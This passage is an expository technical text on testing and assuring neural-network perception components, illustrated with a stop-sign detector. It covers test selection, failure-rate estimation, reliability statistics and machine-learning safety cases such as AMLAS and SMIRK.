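### Finding errors and estimating accuracy

The first setting that Zhang and colleagues tested, a network that reads 94.86% of 10,000 handwritten digits correctly, shows how sharply these two purposes conflict:

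| Method | Mispredictions found | Clusters | Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | Gain from retraining (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.94 |
| DeepGini | 68.75 | 12.75 | 51.94 | 3.41 |
| DSA | 45.25 | 7.5 | 32.03 | 3.71 |

DeepGini found ten times as many mispredictions as random choice, but treating its selection as a typical sample would put the network's accuracy at only about 43%. The estimate from random choice was off by 0.75 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues averaged three runs to get that figure, and a single random sample of this size would usually be off by one or two points.

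Retraining on the inputs selected by *k*-multisection neuron coverage raised accuracy the most, by 4.4 points on average across all the classifiers, even though that method had found few errors. Retraining on DeepGini's selections, which contained the most errors, raised accuracy by 3.6 points, while retraining on DSA's lowered it by 0.3. A selection made up almost entirely of unusual inputs may teach the network too little about ordinary ones.

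Four of the metrics were designed to estimate accuracy, but none of them beat random choice on average. One of them, DeepEST, was off by 22.7 points on classifiers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it selected too many mispredicted inputs. A team that wants an accuracy figure should therefore start with a random sample and keep it separate from the images it selects to find faults. The next section explains how to calculate failure rates from both sets.

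### Networks adapted to a new place

Developers who move a detector from Germany to Britain will probably fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of British images. *MetaSel* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2025) uses the differences between the old network and the new one, which the other methods ignore, to predict which inputs the new network gets wrong.

MetaSel is itself a small neural network. For each image, it receives:

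- the raw class scores of both networks, before softmax, and the differences between them
- whether the two networks chose the same class
- two scores for how well the image fits the data that each network learned from.

Developers train MetaSel on the labelled images used for fine-tuning, plus suitable images from the old network's test set. It learns which patterns go with errors and then ranks the unlabelled images. The reasoning is that fine-tuning moves the network's decision boundaries, so images on which the old and fine-tuned networks disagree probably lie where a boundary moved.

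Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compared MetaSel with ten other methods on 68 fine-tuned networks, labelling 1% to 10% of the test images. MetaSel performed best on average at every labelling budget and at each of three strengths of shift. The second-best method varied, so a team could not have known in advance which alternative to choose. For the largest network, training MetaSel took about 15 minutes and ranking 10,000 images took less than five.

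MetaSel's reported average improvements over the three methods that most often came second range from 28% to 56% under weak and strong shifts. These percentages are shares of the remaining gap to a perfect score. For example, if another method has a TRC of 0.60 and MetaSel reaches 0.72, MetaSel has closed 0.12 of a gap of 0.40, which counts as a 30% improvement even though it found only 20% more errors.

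The evidence also comes entirely from image classifiers and artificial changes such as noise, brightness and JPEG compression. A move to Britain is a different sort of shift, because it changes which side of the road signs stand on and what surrounds them. MetaSel may also miss errors that the new network inherited. If both networks confidently mistake the same kind of advertising board for a stop sign, their agreement makes the answer look reliable.

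### Errors made with high confidence

When the network is confidently wrong, other software in the vehicle gets none of the warning that an uncertain answer would give. Ranking images by uncertainty also puts these errors at the bottom of the labelling list, so these methods can miss the errors that matter most in safety testing.

Hu and colleagues tested this by altering images with noise, blur and changes in brightness and contrast until a network gave a wrong answer with high confidence, above 95% for most data sets. They added these images to the ordinary test data and had each method select as many images as they had added. DeepGini found almost none of the altered images. Random choice found 9%, as expected when selecting one image in eleven. DSA, which measures surprise, also found 9%, although the invented example of the advertising board suggests that it should do better than random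 choice. Averaged over all the methods, TRC fell by 39.8%.

The opposite kind of image caused an even larger drop. Hu and colleagues made images that the networks classified correctly but with low confidence, and again added as many as the team could label. The TRC of the rule based on the top probability fell by 86.85%, from 0.70 to 0.09, which was worse than random choice. DeepGini's fell by 79%. This was close to a worst case, because a method that ranked the added images first would select nothing else. But a less extreme version could easily occur on the road. If the detector gives low confidence to every sign in light rain but classifies nearly all of them correctly, DeepGini will fill the list with rainy frames and find few errors.

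Newer methods combine several signals. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) score each input for ambiguity and atypicality. The ambiguity score is high if the network's internal activity fits another class nearly as well as the chosen one. The atypicality score is high if few training examples of the chosen class produce similar activity, which can expose confident answers on unfamiliar inputs. Compared with 23 other methods, the combined score ranked errors best in 14 of 18 cases and second best in the other four. The cases included ordinary, corrupted and adversarial data.

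This should help if an advertising board produces internal activity unlike that of any stop sign in the network's training data. It cannot help if the board produces the same activity as a real stop sign, because both scores will then be low. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) instead uses disagreement between versions of the network that developers saved during training. This could also reveal some confident errors, unless all the versions make the same mistake.

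Labelling frames at random gives every error a chance of being found, but that chance may be small. If the detector makes a confident error in 0.5% of frames, 150 random frames have a 53% chance of including at least one such error. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 600 frames.

Choosing inputs using information from outside the network is often more efficient. Comparing detections with the map the team uses to monitor missed signs can identify frames where the network may have missed a sign or detected one that doesn't exist, however confident it was. A person still has to check these frames because the map may be out of date. Comparing the detector with a second sensor or a differently designed network works similarly.

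### Taking account of harm

All these comparisons count every misprediction equally, whatever its consequences. If a vehicle misses a sign at 75 metres but detects it at 70, the problem is minor, but missing the sign all the way to the junction can cause a crash. A method that finds a hundred of the minor errors would still score higher than one that finds ten of the dangerous ones.

A simple correction is to rank frames by

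priority = chance of error × harm if the answer is wrong

Suppose one frame comes from a car park at 10 km/h and has a 50% chance of error, and another comes from a fast approach to a blind junction and has a 10% chance. If the team rates the harm of an error at 1 for the car park and 20 for the junction, multiplying chance by harm gives priorities of 0.5 and 2, so the team labels the junction frame first. The team can roughly estimate the harm from the vehicle's speed and a map before anyone labels the frame.

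The team can estimate the chance of error by using its labelled internal test data to find the actual error rate at each level of the DeepGini score. It should not use the score itself as the chance of error, because a score of 0.5 does not mean that half of such answers are wrong. Inputs that the network gets wrong with high confidence will still receive low priorities, so the team also needs to label some randomly chosen inputs from the most dangerous situations.

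Harm also affects when to stop. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStop*, compare the cost *c* of labelling an input with the value *v* of discovering a fault. Their method estimates how often new labels still reveal faults and stops when that rate falls below

τ = c / v

If a label costs €2 and finding a fault is worth €100, labelling stops when fewer than one new label in 50 reveals a fault. In experiments, this stopping rule found 65% to 84% of the faults with 9% to 31% of the labelling budget.

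For a safety-critical detector, the missing 16% to 35% could include the worst faults. It also makes little sense to value every fault equally when one causes unnecessary braking in a car park and another sends the vehicle through a junction. The team could set a higher value for faults in dangerous situations. At €20,000 per fault, for example, it would keep labelling until fewer than one label in 10,000 revealed a new fault, which in practice means using the whole budget. As with the searches for dangerous traffic, a long run without new faults may only reflect the limits of the method, so the team should try another method before it stops.

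## Estimating how often the network will fail

A team can search hard for failures and still not know how often the detector will fail on the road, because the measured failure rate depends on the mix of tests. In Wiesbrock's example, two testers measured accuracies of 94% and 86% for a classifier whose true accuracy was 90.7%. To get the right figure, they had to weight their results by the operational profile, which is the frequency of each kind of input in actual use.

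### Weighting results by frequency

The team first divides the inputs into groups, which statisticians call strata, and measures the failure rate in each. It then multiplies each rate by the group's share of actual use and adds up the results:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here *p₁* is the failure rate in the first group and *w₁* is that group's share. For the stop-sign detector, with invented numbers, the sum might look like this:

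| Condition | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Rain | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Fog | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.38% |

A test set with equal numbers of clear, rainy and foggy images would show a failure rate of about 7%, which is 18 times too high. The team can still use those tests by weighting the results for each condition by its share of use, which gives 0.38%. The last column shows that fog causes more than half of all failures, although it makes up 1% of use.

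Each condition's share must be counted in the same unit as the requirement. If the requirement limits the number of missed signs, the team needs each condition's share of signs rather than frames, because a vehicle that waits at a junction for one minute records 1,800 frames of a single sign.

How the team divides its labelling budget affects the precision of the estimate. With 1,000 images of each condition, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 0.095 percentage points. A random sample of 3,000 images does slightly worse, at 0.11. The best division is in proportion to

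wₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ))

for each group *h*, which gives about 2,060 clear images, 650 rainy ones and 290 foggy ones, and a standard error of 0.076. Clear weather needs the most images because 1,000 of them contain only about one failure, and that uncertain result has a weight of 90%. The team doesn't know the failure rates in advance, but rough values from the internal test data are good enough for planning.

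Weighting works only if every group that occurs in use has some tests, since no weight can replace a missing failure rate. The tests in each group must also resemble that group in actual use. If the team photographed all its foggy signs from 20 metres, the measured failure rate in fog will be too low, and correct weights will not fix it. Wiesbrock proposes subdividing the groups until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each one, but admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically.

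### A statistical model of the deployment

Finding the weights is harder for a full list of conditions. The six stop-sign features have 1,728 combinations, and the team would need a share for each. Multiplying the shares of the separate conditions works only if the conditions are independent, and weather conditions rarely are. Suppose it snows in 5% of hours and is freezing in 10%. Multiplying gives snow above freezing in 4.5% of hours and snow in freezing weather in 0.5%. If snow falls only when it is freezing, the correct figures are zero and 5%.

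Wiesbrock's probabilistically extended ontology (PEON) deals with this problem by adding a probability for every class of situation to an ontology of the ODD. Engineers enter the share of each value separately, along with strict rules, such as snow only in the cold, and looser tendencies, such as gentler curves on faster railway lines. An algorithm then calculates a consistent probability for every combination. The result is a Bayesian network, a model in which the probabilities at each step depend on earlier choices. The team can draw random test cases from it, with more probable situations appearing more often, and recreate them in a simulator.

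Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on a railway, where he sets the share of urban lines at 10% and freight lines at 40%. He makes several other distributions uniform, and the model does not account for drivers slowing down near a level crossing. The demonstration therefore shows how to build such a model, but not how accurately one can predict a failure rate.

However, even rough weights can be a great improvement. Wiesbrock reports that rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial selection in his earlier experiments. In the fog example, someone who puts the share of fog at 2% instead of 1% will estimate a failure rate of 0.58%, which is about one and a half times the true 0.38% but much closer to it than 7%.

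### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the detector fails each test with probability *p*, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the team needs enough tests to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Tests needed without a failure |
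|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A useful approximation is 3 / p. If one test fails, the team needs about 4,740 tests in total to support the 0.1% claim.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) defines 95% confidence to mean that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, which would also depend on what the team knew before the test.

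Requiring zero failures also rejects many good detectors. Suppose the limit is 5% and the detector really misses 2.5% of signs. It will fail a 59-sign test more than three times out of four. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a larger test that allows some failures:

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here *p₀* is the limit and *p* is the rate the team expects, which Wiesbrock sets at about half the limit. The chance of rejecting a detector as good as expected is α. The chance of accepting one exactly at the limit, which matters more for safety, is β. With α at 10% and β at 5%, the two *z* values are 1.28 and 1.64, and the formula gives about 500 signs. The team would accept the detector if it missed no more than 16.

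Measuring a rate precisely takes more tests than checking it against a limit. For a 95% confidence interval that extends a distance *d* on either side of the estimate, Wiesbrock uses

n ≥ (1.96 / d)² × p

If the team expects a rate of 0.38% and wants to know it to within 0.1 percentage points, it needs about 14,600 random tests.

The team should set the number of tests before testing starts. If it checks the result after every batch and stops as soon as the detector passes, a bad detector gets many chances to pass by luck, and the real β will be higher than planned.

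These figures also apply only to an average. Wiesbrock imagines a system that may miss at most one person in 100 million on railway tracks. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally large, the average is almost exactly at the limit, but the system misses dark-skinned people twice as often as allowed. If a limit has to hold for each group, each group needs a full set of tests. For a 0.1% limit in fog, that means 2,995 foggy signs. If the team relied on random recordings in which 1% of signs were foggy, it would have to record about 300,000 signs to get them.

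### Video frames are not independent tests

All these formulas assume that one result gives no information about the next, which is clearly false for consecutive video frames. Suppose the detector passes 3,000 frames, 50 from each of 60 approaches. If all the frames from an approach always give the same result, the team has effectively run only 60 tests and can claim a failure rate below about 5%, not 0.1%.

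Most cases lie between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent tests as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of frames per approach and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 frames are worth about 118 independent ones. The simplest solution is to count each approach as one test, and to count several approaches to the same sign as one if they took place in similar conditions.

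In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) model such dependence by adding a separate probability that one failure directly follows another. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) cite later work of this kind in which even small departures from independence had a significant effect. A team that is unsure how closely its tests are related should therefore calculate its claim for several plausible values of ρ and report the least favourable result.

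### Using fault-finding tests in the estimate

Random samples are good for estimating how often the network will fail, but they reveal few errors. Methods that rank images by uncertainty or surprise find more errors, but the images they select are poor for estimation. A team can use both kinds of test in one estimate if it records how it chose each image.

Suppose a team has 10,000 unlabelled frames. It labels the 100 most suspicious and finds 40 errors. It then labels 200 of the other 9,900 at random and finds two errors, or 1%, which suggests about 99 errors among all 9,900. The estimated total is 40 + 99 = 139 errors, or 1.39% of the 10,000 frames. Treating all 300 labelled frames as one sample would give 42 errors in 300, or 14%.

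The team can also choose every frame at random but give suspicious frames a higher chance. It then divides each error by the probability of choosing that frame:

estimate = (1 / nN) × Σ zᵢ / πᵢ

*N* is the number of frames in the pool, *n* is the number of draws, *zᵢ* is 1 if the network makes an error on frame *i* and 0 otherwise, and *πᵢ* is the probability of choosing frame *i* in one draw. An error that was ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the team repeated the sampling many times.

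A single estimate can still be far off. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 frames look suspicious and contain 100 errors, while the other 9,500 contain 19, so the true error rate is 1.19%. If the team draws 100 frames from each group, it will typically find about 20 errors among the suspicious frames and none among the others, which gives an estimate of 1.0%. But about 18% of the time, the second group will contribute at least one error. Each such error counts 19 times as much as one from the first group, so a single one raises the estimate to about 1.95%. Errors that the network makes with high confidence can therefore distort this estimate too.

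Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, developed this idea into DeepEST, which adapts its choices as it goes along. It picks the first frame at random. After that, it uses one of two rules, chosen by chance. With a probability of 80%, it favours frames with suspicious scores, provided that the sample already contains a sufficiently suspicious one. Otherwise it picks any remaining frame at random, so that it can also discover errors elsewhere. At each step, DeepEST estimates the total number of errors as

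errors found so far + z / q

where *z* is 1 if the new frame is an error and *q* was the probability of choosing it. The final estimate is the average over all the steps, divided by the size of the pool.

Guerriero and colleagues report that DeepEST found 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods. Their detailed results show that this holds only for accurate networks. These are average numbers of errors among 200 labelled images, with the network's confidence as the suspicion score:

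| Network and task | True accuracy | Random sampling | DeepEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, handwritten digits | 99.05% | 1.9 | 44.6 |
| VGG16, 10 kinds of object | 93.59% | 12.6 | 85.0 |
| ConvNet12, 10 kinds of object | 80.66% | 37.9 | 106.1 |
| VGG16, 100 kinds of object | 70.48% | 57.3 | 131.2 |

The accuracy estimates in this study were about as good as those from other methods. Three years later, in a larger comparison called *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) tested eight sampling methods, including their own DeepEST, on 11 networks with 200 labels each. DeepEST found the most errors in seven of nine comparisons on classifiers, but its accuracy estimates were mostly worse than those from simple random sampling. A simpler method, which draws frames in proportion to their suspicion score and corrects with the formula above, was a better compromise between finding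 errors and estimating accuracy. On handwritten digits it found about 70 errors, against 80 for DeepEST and 15 for random sampling, and its estimates were similar to those from random sampling. On images with 100 classes, however, random sampling gave significantly better estimates than this method when confidence was the score.

These results are much better than the average error of 22.7 percentage points that Zhang and colleagues found for DeepEST on classifiers. Their error was probably larger because they defined estimated accuracy as the share of correct answers among the selected inputs, without DeepEST's correction. Their figure is therefore weak evidence of how accurate DeepEST is with the correction.

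### Failures too rare to observe

The requirement of 95% correct frames is easy to test, because a few hundred signs are enough. Claims about the whole vehicle are harder to test, because the acceptable failure rate may be millions of times lower. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the US research organisation RAND, applied the formula for failure-free tests to fatal crashes. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, travelling day and night at 25 miles per hour. Developers change their software far more often than that, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that tests can support a reliability claim only for the version tested.

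Importance sampling can reduce the number of tests by running dangerous situations far more often than they really occur and then correcting for this. Suppose that a bus hides the stop sign until the last moment, with low sun behind it, in one approach in 100,000, and that the vehicle fails in a tenth of these. This causes one failure per million approaches, so ordinary simulation would need about a million runs to see one. If the team instead runs 1,000 simulations and puts the bus and the sun in half of them, it will see about 50 failures. The situation is now 50,000 times as common as on the road, so each failure counts as 1/50,000:

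50 × (1/50,000) / 1,000 = 1 in a million

The method needs a trustworthy simulator and a good estimate of how often the situation occurs. If the bus and the low sun actually coincide in one approach in 20,000, the calculated rate is five times too low. The method also works only for dangers that the testers know about. From the other 500 simulations, all without a failure, the team can conclude only that the vehicle fails in less than about 0.6% of ordinary approaches. That limit is 6,000 times the one-in-a-million rate the team calculated for this one danger, so the total failure rate could be far higher than one in a million.

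Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a program that controls the vehicles around the one being tested in simulation and learns when an aggressive manoeuvre, such as cutting in, is most likely to cause a crash. Most of the time, these vehicles drive normally. The program records how much more likely it made each manoeuvre than it is in normal traffic, so that researchers can correct the crash rate. The method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating normal traffic, but it still relies on the traffic model for the true probabilities. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that such approaches typically need either validated models or detailed data.

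### Taking earlier evidence into account

The road-mileage calculation leaves out what the team already knows from simulations, track tests and experience with similar systems. Bayesian inference can include this evidence. It starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates them with the test results. But when a test produces few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify an exact probability for every possible rate.

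Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the lowest confidence that is consistent with them. Suppose that the assessor has a prior confidence *a* that the failure rate is no higher than a goal *g*, and wants to claim that it is no higher than a less strict limit *b*. After *n* tests without a failure, the lowest possible confidence in the claim is

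a(1 − g)ⁿ / [a(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The formula assumes the worst on both sides. A good system is only just good enough to meet the goal, and a bad one is only just worse than the limit, which makes the two as hard to tell apart as possible. With a goal of one failure in 100,000 and a limit of one in 10,000, the number of tests for 95% confidence depends strongly on the prior:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Tests needed without a failure |
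|---|---|
| 90% | About 8,300 |
| 75% | About 20,500 |
| 50% | About 32,700 |

The calculation without a prior required 29,956 tests. Strong earlier evidence therefore cuts the number of tests by more than two-thirds, but an assessor with only 50% confidence needs more tests than without a prior. The reduction depends on whether the 90% confidence is justified. Salako and Muhammad suggest basing it on independent test results, the quality of the development process and experience with comparable systems, and repeating the calculation with any other defensible values. Confidence is harder to justify for neural networks because much of the traditional evidence, such as code review, isn't available.

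An ordinary Bayesian calculation can hide how much the prior matters. Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many demands on-demand software must handle without a failure to show a 99% chance of handling the next 46 correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the answer is 4,602. They then kept only that prior's probabilities that the failure rate is below one in a million, between that and one in 10,000, or higher. The worst case consistent with those probabilities requires 46,861 demands without a failure, about ten times as many, so the exact shape of the seemingly neutral uniform prior accounts for most of the apparent evidence in the first calculation.

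If one demand fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. Developers may prefer to fix the problem and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 analysis by Littlewood and Wright, who showed that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume the repair changed nothing. This makes sense for a neural network because retraining to fix one error can cause others.

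In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad show that the record must also include the type of each failure. They consider a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a vehicle's driving and can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. In one scenario, an assessor has 90% prior confidence in the monitor and reaches 95% after a long run without failures. Then the monitor fails once. If the log doesn't record the type of failure, a further run without failures can restore the 95%. If the log records a needless intervention, the lowest possible confidence drops to zero and never recovers.

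The confidence drops to zero because the assessor has stated a belief only about the total failure rate. That belief allows for a good monitor that never intervenes needlessly and makes only the other kind of error. If a good monitor must behave that way, a needless intervention proves that this monitor is not a good one. The confidence can recover if the assessor can also justify a tiny minimum probability for each type of error, such as one in 10¹⁵. The drop is therefore a worst case under weak beliefs, not evidence that the monitor is bad, but it shows that leaving out details can make a claim look stronger than it should. The stop-sign team should record missed signs and false detections separately, and decide what it believes about each before the test.

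### Failures with causes nobody has seen

A long list of known causes doesn't show how much is missing from it. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives an approximate answer:

chance that the next failure has a new cause ≈ causes seen exactly once / failures recorded

If we remove one failure from the records at random, its cause will be missing from the remaining records only if that cause occurred just once. The share of failures whose cause occurred just once therefore indicates how often a new failure will have a new cause.

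Suppose engineers have sorted 400 failures of the stop-sign detector into 60 causes, 12 of which produced only one failure each. About 3% of future failures (12 / 400) should then have a cause that is not on the list. If the detector fails once in 10,000 signs overall, the engineers can estimate that causes they have not yet seen will lead to about three failures per million signs.

The estimate works only if the failures come from ordinary operation. Failures found by searching for boundary cases are unsuitable because the search affects how often each cause appears. The result also depends on how engineers define a cause. If they treat "low sun" as one cause, it may have occurred 50 times, but if they divide it by season, road and type of sign, many of the new causes will have occurred only once and the estimate will rise. They should therefore agree on the categories before they count.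 The estimate covers how often failures occur but not how much harm they cause, and the missing 3% could include the only failure that sends a vehicle into a junction at full speed.

### When the profile is wrong or changes

Every weighted estimate depends on the operational profile, and the profile is often the least certain part. In the fog example, the failure rates could be exactly right and the overall figure still wrong:

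| Clear | Rain | Fog | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.5% | 9% | 0.5% | 0.28% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.38% |
| 88% | 9% | 3% | 0.78% |
| 85% | 10% | 5% | 1.19% |

The last row might describe a foggy November. A team that reports a failure rate of 0.38% for the year would be right on average, but the vehicles would fail three times as often in that month. If the weather records are consistent with anything from 0.5% to 3% fog, the team should report a range of 0.28% to 0.78%, and add the uncertainty from the tests. Labelling more images does not narrow the part of the range that comes from the weather.

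Setting a separate limit for each condition avoids much of this problem. If the detector fails in no more than 1% of cases in clear weather, in rain and in fog, its overall failure rate cannot exceed 1%, however often each condition occurs. The detector in the example fails in 20% of cases in fog, so its owner has to improve it, exclude fog from the ODD or accept that its safety depends on how often there is fog.

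Even limits for each condition do not help if the condition itself changes. Fog may be thicker in a new city, or stop signs more faded. Guerriero and colleagues warn in their 2021 paper that a sample chosen only to represent the expected use can overestimate accuracy when the actual use differs. Their own method can have the same problem, because its correction makes the result representative of the pool of recorded frames. If those frames were recorded last summer, the estimate reflects last summer's conditions.

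The team can track part of the change without labels. Weather records and vehicle logs show how much the vehicles drive in rain, fog and darkness, so the team can update the weights every week. To detect changes within a condition, people have to label new images. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) proposes labelling samples of the deployed system's data and using them to re-estimate accuracy and improve the network. For the stop-sign detector, labelling 300 random signs a month would reveal a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 5%, but not from 0.1% to 0.2%.

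A developer can also limit the harm while the profile is still uncertain. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping, in which the developer deploys a small number of vehicles first and uses their safe operation to support a slightly larger deployment. At each stage, the developer claims only that the vehicles will operate safely for a limited further period. This avoids having to prove a tiny failure rate in advance, but the first passengers and the people around them still bear some of the risk. The argument also works only if conditions in the next stage resemble those in the last, so a year of safe driving in Phoenix provides little evidence about driving in fog.

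## Turning test results into a safety argument

To conclude from a failure rate of 0.38% that a vehicle is ready for the road, engineers also have to argue that the tests resembled real driving, that the rate is low enough, and that the detector in the vehicle is the one the team tested. They set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The law requires a safety case in some industries.

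### Claims, strategies, context and evidence

Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a shape for each kind of statement:

| Element | Shape | Content | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The detector meets its safety requirements within the ODD |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How a claim splits into smaller ones | Argue for each requirement separately |
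| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information that limits the claim | The ODD and the camera specification |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Something the argument takes as true | The hazard analysis of the vehicle is correct |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a choice | The network is too large for formal proof, so the team relies on tests |
| Solution | Circle | Evidence | The verification report |

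The main claim is at the top of the diagram, and engineers split it into smaller claims until they can support each one directly with evidence. This makes disagreements easier to locate. For example, a reviewer may accept every number in the verification report but reject the claim that the test images resemble the roads in the ODD.

Many safety cases need similar arguments, so engineers also write patterns, which are diagrams with blanks for the details of a particular system. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument can be dangerous if it does not suit the new system. A team could fill in every blank correctly and still have a bad argument, for instance if the new vehicle has a different camera and the pattern has no claim about the camera.

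### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method for machine-learning components, provides a pattern for each of six stages:

1. **Scoping.** The team decides which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. **Requirements.** It turns them into something measurable, such as a minimum score across the table of six features.
3. **Data management.** It specifies and collects the three data sets, and checks that they are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.
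4. **Model learning.** Developers train candidate networks, choose one with the internal test data and record their reasons.
5. **Verification.** Other people test the chosen network on the verification data.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the network in the vehicle, tests it there and monitors it.

The stages often repeat. If the detector fails in fog at stage 5, the team may have to collect more data or change the requirement.

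AMLAS covers only the component and assumes that the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle is correct. If that analysis omitted the danger of stopping suddenly for a sign that isn't there, the detector could pass all six stages and still cause crashes. The team therefore also needs a safety case for the vehicle. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes an argument that covers the whole system.

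The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and on networks that finish learning before deployment. Researchers have since applied it to a system that learned to recommend doses for patients with sepsis through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. However, Paterson and colleagues say that their work is not primarily about generative models such as large language models. The verification stage would be hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because it has no narrow ODD and its prompts often have no single correct answer.

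### The verification argument for the stop-sign detector

The verification pattern starts with the claim that the component meets a requirement. In this example, the requirement is that the detector finds the stop sign in at least 95% of frames within 80 metres. Four smaller claims support the main claim. The table below lists them and adds a possible defeater for each, meaning a fact that would make the claim false or its evidence worthless.

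| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The test results meet the requirement | 96.2% of frames correct over 800 approaches to different signs | Only 88% of frames are correct in heavy rain |
| The test data suffice for the operating context | Image counts for each combination of conditions, and a comparison with recordings from the road | Wet leaves cover some signs every autumn, but no test image shows them |
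| The test platform is representative | The same recordings give the same boxes on the test computer and in the vehicle | The vehicle's computer skips frames when it gets hot |
| Verification was independent of development | Records of who had access to the data, and where and when each recording took place | Developers trained on other recordings of the same signs |

The first claim needs a margin for chance. Suppose the share of correct frames varies between approaches with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If each approach counts as one measurement, the standard error is 10 / √800 = 0.35 points. The lower 95% confidence limit is 96.2 − 1.64 × 0.35 = 95.6%, so the detector passes overall. But if 50 of the approaches were in heavy rain and averaged 88%, the upper limit for heavy rain is about 90%. The requirement has to hold in rain too, so the claim is false. The team has to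 improve the detector or remove heavy rain from the ODD.

The claim about the data is usually the hardest to support. In the AMLAS pattern, the data must be sufficient to verify the *intent* of the requirement. The intent is that the vehicle stops at stop signs, so 10,000 images of clean signs in sunshine would not be enough, even if the written requirement never mentioned dirt. Coverage counts show that the team tested the conditions it listed. The list of known problematic inputs and the searches for boundary cases help show that it also looked for weaknesses. None of this rules out failures caused by an unlisted condition, such as wet leaves, so the team should include its estimate of how often failures have new causes.

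"Platform" means everything that stands in for the real vehicle during a test, including the computer, the camera and any simulator. If some of the evidence, such as a fog threshold from DeepCert, comes from synthetic fog, the team also needs a claim that the detector reacts to synthetic fog as it does to real fog. Photographs of signs in real fog could support that claim.

Independence is easier to prove if the team keeps records from the start. An access log is much stronger evidence that nobody looked at the verification images than a statement written a year later. The log should also show whether developers used the images to set the detector's confidence threshold.

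The pattern has an optional branch for formal proof. This branch needs evidence that the proof succeeded, that the mathematical model matches the network and its environment, and that the proved property captures the intent of the requirement. For a large detector, the team would probably omit this branch and justify relying on tests.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete one for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. They followed AMLAS and produced all 34 documents and other items it calls for, including the data.

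SMIRK works on a simulated country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, the anomaly detector, then checks whether the object resembles the training data. If it does not, SMIRK does not brake. This "safety cage" is meant to keep the car from braking for harmless objects.

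The simulator offered eight kinds of pedestrian. Three appeared in the development data, two in the internal test data, and the other three (a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker) only in the verification data. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network led the verification. The 202,712 pedestrian images in the verification data came from 1,848 simulated walks, so there were far fewer independent tests than images.

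| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
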